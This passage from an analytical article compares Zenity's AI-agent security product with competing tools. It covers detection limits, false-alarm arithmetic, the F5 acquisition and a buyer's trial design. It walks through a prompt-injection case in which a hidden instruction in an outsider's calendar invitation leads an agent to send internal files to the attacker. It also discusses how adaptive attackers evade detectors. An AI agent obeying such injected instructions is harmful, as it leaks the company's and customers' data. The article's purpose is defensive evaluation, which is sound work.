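Fixed rules also make mistakes. Zenity says they misfire on ambiguous or legitimate language, and offers its language-model detections as the remedy. But according to the manual, those detections run separately from the agent's work to avoid making users wait, so an action could finish before the model has judged it. If Boundaries works the same way, its judgement of intent would mostly produce alerts, and simpler rules would do most of the blocking.

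That might not be a great loss. Zenity's main example of Boundaries detecting "the full chain, and intent" is an agent that touched sensitive data three steps ago and is now sending something out. A rule can catch this using a record of the earlier step, without inferring the agent's intent. Zenity says about a third of the rules it supplies are for sequences like this.

### Following the whole session

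Zenity also argues against judging prompts one at a time because attacks can develop over several interactions. In March 2026 it announced an engine that follows chains of events across users, agents and sessions to catch such attacks. This tracking could matter in cases like Anand's example of a calendar invitation, which resembles the Comet attack that Zenity Labs demonstrated.

An employee asks an agent to prepare for tomorrow's meetings. One invitation, from an outsider, contains a hidden instruction. The agent reads the calendar, opens some internal files and sends their contents to the outsider. The employee has allowed each of these actions and might have wanted all three on another day. As Anand put it, "every step was permitted, but the intent was not followed."

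One rule that would stop this is to require the employee's confirmation before an agent that has read material from outside the company sends internal files to an unapproved address. The rule would work however the hidden instruction was worded, because it doesn't depend on recognising the instruction. But it would also hold up a draft contract that the employee wanted to send to a new client. Exempting everyone invited to the meeting would also exempt the attacker, who is one of them. It would be safer to exempt a list of existing clients' addresses and, for anyone else, show the employee the files and the recipient when asking for confirmation.

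Whether Zenity can stop the action in time also depends on where the agent runs. In Copilot Studio, Zenity could apply such a rule before the files left. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Zenity's manual, the team would get an alert minutes later.

F5 says that adding its traffic checks could block the hidden instruction while still letting the agent read the invitation and finish its work. The employee would prefer that, but it depends on recognising the instruction, which is harder than holding back a file.

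Following a session also depends on how much of it Zenity retains. Microsoft supplies only recent messages with each tool call, and Zenity says it keeps descriptive data about activity for three months but never stores the text. It could have a record that an agent opened the payroll file last Tuesday, but it would presumably have to fetch the text again to check whether today's email contains salaries from that file. A longer history also makes crude rules less useful, because over three months almost any office agent will have read something sensitive and sent something out.

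### How the checks fail

A missed attack doesn't appear in the list of alerts, so the retailer would hear of it from a customer's complaint or from testers it had hired. A false alarm is easier to notice, because blocked employees complain or the queue of alerts grows. Delay shows up as a slow agent or, with Copilot Studio's default setting, as tool calls that went ahead without an answer from the provider.

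Zenity records when one agent hands work to another, but it can't follow that work into a platform the customer hasn't connected. If Zenity can send alerts about the receiving agent but can't block it, the last chance to stop a harmful action is at the handover, when the action may still look harmless.

Attacks are presumably a tiny share of what agents do, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would catch nine or ten malicious actions and raise about 1,000 false alarms. These figures are illustrative, not Zenity's.

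- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so 9 or 10
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes each, an analyst would need about 84 hours to review them all. If the detector blocks actions instead of raising alarms, no one has to review them first, but about 1,000 legitimate actions fail.

False alarms are a bigger problem for larger companies. The support agent makes perhaps two tool calls for each of its 400 daily emails, so it would cause less than one false alarm a day. A company with a thousand such agents would have about 800 a day. Raising the detector's catch rate to 100% would catch, on average, only half an attack more per million actions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms per million actions, and roughly one alarm in twelve would be real.

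Zenity says its language-model detections "reduce alert noise and improve precision", but gives no error rates with that claim. A customer could measure false alarms in detection-only mode. To measure missed attacks, it would need testers who are free to change their methods when an attempt fails. Recent research generally finds that detectors that perform well against a fixed set of attacks miss many more when attackers can study the detectors and adapt. Anand similarly told Techzine that once a company defines a boundary, "attackers learn to exploit it".

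In the example, if attackers adapted and the catch rate fell from 95% to 50%, five of the ten attacks would get through and the retailer would still have its 1,000 false alarms. A list of permitted addresses is less vulnerable to adaptation, because rewording the hidden instruction doesn't add the attacker's address to the list. The retailer could therefore set fixed limits on actions it can't undo, such as sending customer records outside the company, and use the detector to raise alerts about the rest.

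## Comparing Zenity's claims with those of its competitors

The retailer could set many of these limits without buying Zenity. Microsoft and Amazon build controls into their products for running agents, large security companies have added agents to what they already monitor, and several smaller companies sell products similar to Zenity's.

### The alternatives at their best

Microsoft's advantage is that it runs Copilot Studio. KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition* notes that Microsoft now gives every new Copilot Studio agent its own identity. This is one of the measures NIST recommends. Agent 365, which Microsoft announced in November 2025, gives administrators a register of their company's agents. Microsoft's security product, Defender, can also act as the outside provider that checks Copilot Studio's tool calls, so a Defender customer could have tool calls checked at the same point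 as a Zenity customer.

Amazon's AgentCore Policy, announced in December 2025, checks the tool calls that pass through AgentCore's gateway. A developer can describe a rule, such as a maximum refund, in ordinary language, and the service turns it into a formal access rule. Because the gateway applies the rule outside the model, an attacker can't get around it by rewording an injected instruction.

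Platform owners can also fix the product, as Perplexity did when it blocked its browser's access to local files. But their controls work best on their own platforms. If the retailer had agents in Copilot Studio, Salesforce and Amazon Bedrock, it might have to maintain three sets of rules and would have trouble tracking work that moved between the platforms.

Vendors of large security suites promise to solve that problem by combining agent data with the data they already hold on a company's staff, devices and networks. Palo Alto Networks (2026) says its product, Prisma AIRS, finds agents, tests their behaviour before launch and controls them while they run. It acquired much of this technology by buying Portkey, which supplied a gateway for agents' traffic, Koi, which protects agents on employees' devices, and CyberArk, which manages identities. If an agent began copying files at night, an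 analyst with all of these products could check whose account it was using and whether that person's laptop had a virus.

CrowdStrike can make a similar case, since many companies already run its monitoring program on their laptops. Wiz, which belongs to Google, can show what an agent can access alongside the rest of a company's cloud systems. F5 had its own product before it agreed to buy Zenity. F5 (2026) describes a platform that finds AI use from network traffic, without connecting to each app. The platform can also run on a company's own premises, which would suit a bank that can't send its data to an outside service.

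Among the specialists, Obsidian Security and Reco started by securing online business software, and they already track the accounts and connections through which an agent in a product like Salesforce gets its data. Noma Security concentrates on AI models and agents. In 2025 its researchers reported a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked customer records, so Zenity isn't the only specialist with research of this kind. Nokod Security checks low-code apps, which was Zenity's original business. Nokod could suit a company with thousands of such apps and only a few agents.

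The table sets Zenity, as the specialist, beside one platform owner and two larger security companies. It mostly reflects the companies' own descriptions.

| | Zenity | Microsoft | Palo Alto Networks | F5's existing platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Business software, cloud services and devices | Mainly Microsoft's own products | Business software, cloud services and devices | AI traffic that F5's products can inspect |
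| Inventory | Through platform owners' interfaces and a program on devices | Agent 365's register | Includes agents that the security team didn't approve | From network traffic |
| Posture checks | Rules for settings and access | Exposure paths and identity controls | Tests of agents before launch | Simulated attacks before launch |
| Inline blocking | Varies by platform | Copilot Studio tool calls, through Defender | Through gateways | Prompts, outputs and tool use |
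| Local agents | Monitoring program on each machine | Compliance policy in Intune, its device manager | Koi | Through their network traffic |
| Evidence of results | Figures from unnamed customers | Logs that customers can use for their own tests | Cites Gartner's assessment, but no test scores | "Up to 98.2%" effective, with no tester named |

### Claims that several companies make

All three security companies in the table say they cover the whole life of an AI system or agent, from finding it to controlling it while it runs, and all three mention intent, so these phrases won't help a buyer choose between them. Palo Alto Networks tells buyers to look for a platform that discovers every agent, enforces policy before actions execute and responds when behaviour "deviates from intent", which could also describe Zenity. F5 says its platform classifies the intent behind each workflow.

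Zenity (2026) also calls itself the first security and governance platform "purpose-built for AI agents". Whether that is true depends on what counts as purpose-built, because Zenity described its product as security for low-code apps until 2023. Zenity argues that adapting traditional security tools to agents doesn't work. Its own history is a partial counterexample, because it successfully adapted a low-code security product to agents, although low-code apps were probably a better starting point than laptops or networks would have been.

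### What Zenity's reputation is worth

Zenity's best-known endorsement comes from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. In a report dated 17 April 2026, Gartner named Zenity the company to beat in AI agent governance. Gartner praised the product's focus on agents, its attention to intent, and its coverage of business software, clouds and devices. It also cited "continued end-user interest".

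According to Claw Times, Gartner's analysts used six criteria: technical capabilities, customer implementations, potential customer base, business model, partnerships and the broader ecosystem. Most of these concern Zenity's business prospects, and a company could do well on those even if its detector missed half of all attacks.

Gartner also credited Zenity for contributing to OWASP's and MITRE's lists of risks and attacks. It said this work creates demand that Zenity's product can meet and makes Zenity harder to displace. That is probably right, but it is also a reason for buyers to be careful, because Zenity starts with an advantage when products are compared against a list it helped to write.

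Gartner says in its disclaimer that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact, and that it doesn't advise choosing only the vendors with the highest ratings. In June 2026 it gave Palo Alto Networks the same title, "company to beat", for AI security platforms, and one analyst, Mark Wah, worked on both reports. The reports cover different categories, so they don't conflict, but a buyer can't use the title to choose between the two products. Gartner picked Palo Alto Networks partly for its large customer base, which makes the new product easier to sell.

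Zenity lists nine mentions in Gartner reports since February 2025. In six of them, Gartner names Zenity as a "sample" or "representative" vendor, meaning an example of a company that sells a given type of product. Gartner's user review page showed only one rating of Zenity, which was five out of five.

The claim that revenue tripled in each of the past two years, a ninefold increase overall, is stronger evidence of demand. Zenity said in August that it was on track to triple revenue again this year. But sales show only that customers expected protection. Customers may not know whether they got it, because a year without an incident could mean that the product worked or that nobody attacked.

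Zenity says most of its customers are among the world's largest companies, and KBY Technologies cites a GovInfoSecurity report that it has more than 50 customers. With so few customers, a few big contracts could account for much of its growth. Large companies often test a security product before buying it, so their choice is some evidence in Zenity's favor, but outsiders can't see what they tested.

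The August announcement named one customer, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp., whose security chief praised the product. SoftBank Vision Fund 2, part of the same corporate group, invested in Zenity in that round. The praise may well be sincere, but a customer with no ties to Zenity's investors would be a better reference.

### The missing head-to-head test

No independent laboratory appears to have published a test comparing Zenity with its competitors, though two have published methods for testing products of this general kind.

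NSS Labs (2026) released its test method in April. It covers eight areas, including agents' tool use, data leaks and the accuracy of policy enforcement, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. It says it won't declare a single winner. Each product is tested against the features its vendor advertises, so a buyer would have to check that two products had faced the same tests before comparing their scores.

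F5, Amazon and Microsoft supported an earlier NSS Labs white paper on testing, according to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026). All three sell products that the testing method could cover, and F5 may soon own Zenity, though their support doesn't make the method unsound.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* describes 32 scenarios covering what goes into an AI system, what comes out, and what it retrieves. No vendor commissions the tests. SecureIQLab planned to consider up to 20 vendors and publish results before the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Even a good result for Zenity would only partly support its main claim, which is about sequences of actions.

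Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* rates 100 agents on how easily attackers can compromise them, how much damage could follow and how well their defences work. It may help a company decide which agents to allow, but it doesn't rate the products that guard them.

F5 says its figure of "up to 98.2%" comes from independent testing, but its announcement doesn't name the tester or give a rate of false alarms. Even if the product stopped 98.2% of attempts under all conditions, an attacker could send 39 emails in an afternoon. If each email had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.982³⁹, or about 51%.

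### What F5 is buying

F5 announced on 3 December 2026 that it would pay about $700m for Zenity. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported a higher price of $900m, with $750m in cash and $150m in stock. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* also put the value at roughly $900m, or nearly $1bn including further components and shares to retain employees.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each figure includes. F5's price is "cash-free, debt-free", which usually means that the buyer pays extra for any cash the company holds, and Zenity had raised $125m only four months earlier. F5's figure also leaves out the shares for employees. Faisal (2026) makes the same point in *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* about an earlier report of talks on a deal worth about $1bn. Investors had valued Zenity at $500m in August, so even the lower price is 40% higher than that valuation.

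F5 expects to complete the purchase between January and March 2027, if regulators approve. It will pay with its own cash and a loan of up to $500m. It forecasts that Zenity will contribute about $20m of revenue in the financial year ending September 2027. That would cover six to nine months, which suggests annual revenue of $27m to $40m. The price would be roughly 18 to 26 times that, so F5 is paying mainly for growth it expects later.

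The plan is to combine Zenity's knowledge of each agent's purpose with F5's control of network traffic. Otto reports that Zenity would give F5's products a description of a particular agent's normal behaviour, and that F5's traffic records would help train Zenity's behavioural models. Customers may want to ask which of their records F5 would use for that training and whether they can refuse.

F5's extra reach could be useful when a platform gives Zenity only records of past activity. Suppose the retailer's staff use an agent on such a platform, and the agent calls the retailer's own order system. If that system sits behind F5's equipment, F5 could stop a harmful order before it goes through. But if an agent in Copilot Studio sends an email through Microsoft's own mail service, the message may never pass through anything F5 controls.

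In return, customers lose an independent supplier. Zenity could recommend whichever additional control suited a customer, whereas F5 has a reason to recommend its own. Microsoft might also become less willing to work with a company that competes with it in security, a risk that KBY Technologies says was raised by the analyst firm Futurum. I think this risk is smaller than it first appears, because CrowdStrike also competes with Microsoft's Defender and still has a connection to Copilot Studio. A buyer should still get a written commitment to the connections it needs.

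Choosing another specialist might not avoid the problem. In November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing agents, 28 of which already belonged to a larger company. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* predicted that most of the start-ups in a prominent security contest would not mature as independent platforms.

Integration could also be slow. Futurum counts Zenity as F5's fourth AI-related purchase since June 2025. The earlier ones include the $180m purchase of CalypsoAI, which tests and protects AI systems, and SurePath AI, which finds AI use on a network. KBY Technologies expects customers to have separate consoles and licences until F5 can show a single policy across all the products. F5 expects the deal to reduce its profit margin by about one percentage point this financial year, and Deutscher reports that F5 doesn't expect margins to grow again until fiscal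 2029.

GovInfoSecurity reports that F5 will continue to sell Zenity as a separate product, but KBY Technologies couldn't find that promise in F5's press release. Buyers should judge Zenity by the product they can install now and treat any combined product with F5 as a possible extra.

### A trial that a buyer can run

Without a public comparison, a buyer can run its own. The retailer could build 40 test agents across the platforms it uses, including a few on employees' laptops. It would give 20 of them known faults, such as a password in the instructions or access open to the whole company, and set up the other 20 correctly. The suppliers shouldn't know how many agents there are or where they run.

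The agents need fake customer records and mailboxes that the retailer controls, so a successful attack harms nobody. Testers then send harmless attacks through routes outsiders could use, such as support emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. Meanwhile, employees give the same agents ordinary work, including awkward but legitimate requests, such as sending a contract to a new client.

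The testers should first run every attack without a security product, because the model will sometimes ignore an injected instruction by itself. If an attack succeeds in 20 of 50 unprotected runs and in 2 of 50 with the product, the product has prevented about 90% of the successes. It should not be credited with all 48 failures, because about 30 of them would have happened without it.

| Measure | How to score it |
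|---|---|
| Agents found | Share of the 40 agents in the inventory after an agreed time |
| Faults found | Share of the planted faults found, and false findings on the 20 sound agents |
| Actions stopped in time | Harmful actions that never happened; count later alerts separately |
| False blocks | Legitimate actions stopped, per 1,000 |
| Delay | Typical added time, and the added time for the slowest 1% of actions |

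The slowest responses matter because a product that usually takes a fifth of a second could still exceed Copilot Studio's one-second limit when it is busy.

Small trials give only rough estimates. If a product stops 19 of 20 independent attacks, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%, so a competitor that stops 17 may be just as good. Legitimate actions are easier to test in large numbers. If a product wrongly blocks none of 3,000, the retailer can be about 95% confident that its true rate of false blocks is below 0.1%. After the first round, the testers should adapt the attacks that failed and try again.

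The retailer should also run the trial without a new product, after narrowing the agents' access and turning on the controls it already has from Microsoft or Amazon. If that stops nearly as many attacks as a new product does, the retailer may only need to buy an inventory of its agents.

Adding the scores into a single total would be a mistake, because the right balance between stopping attacks and allowing normal actions depends on the agent. Suppose one product stops 45 of 50 attacks but wrongly blocks 12 of 3,000 normal actions, while another stops 35 and blocks no normal actions. The stricter product would wrongly block about three of the support agent's 800 daily tool calls. The retailer would probably accept that to protect its customer records, but would have little reason to do so for the agent that reads out the canteen menu.
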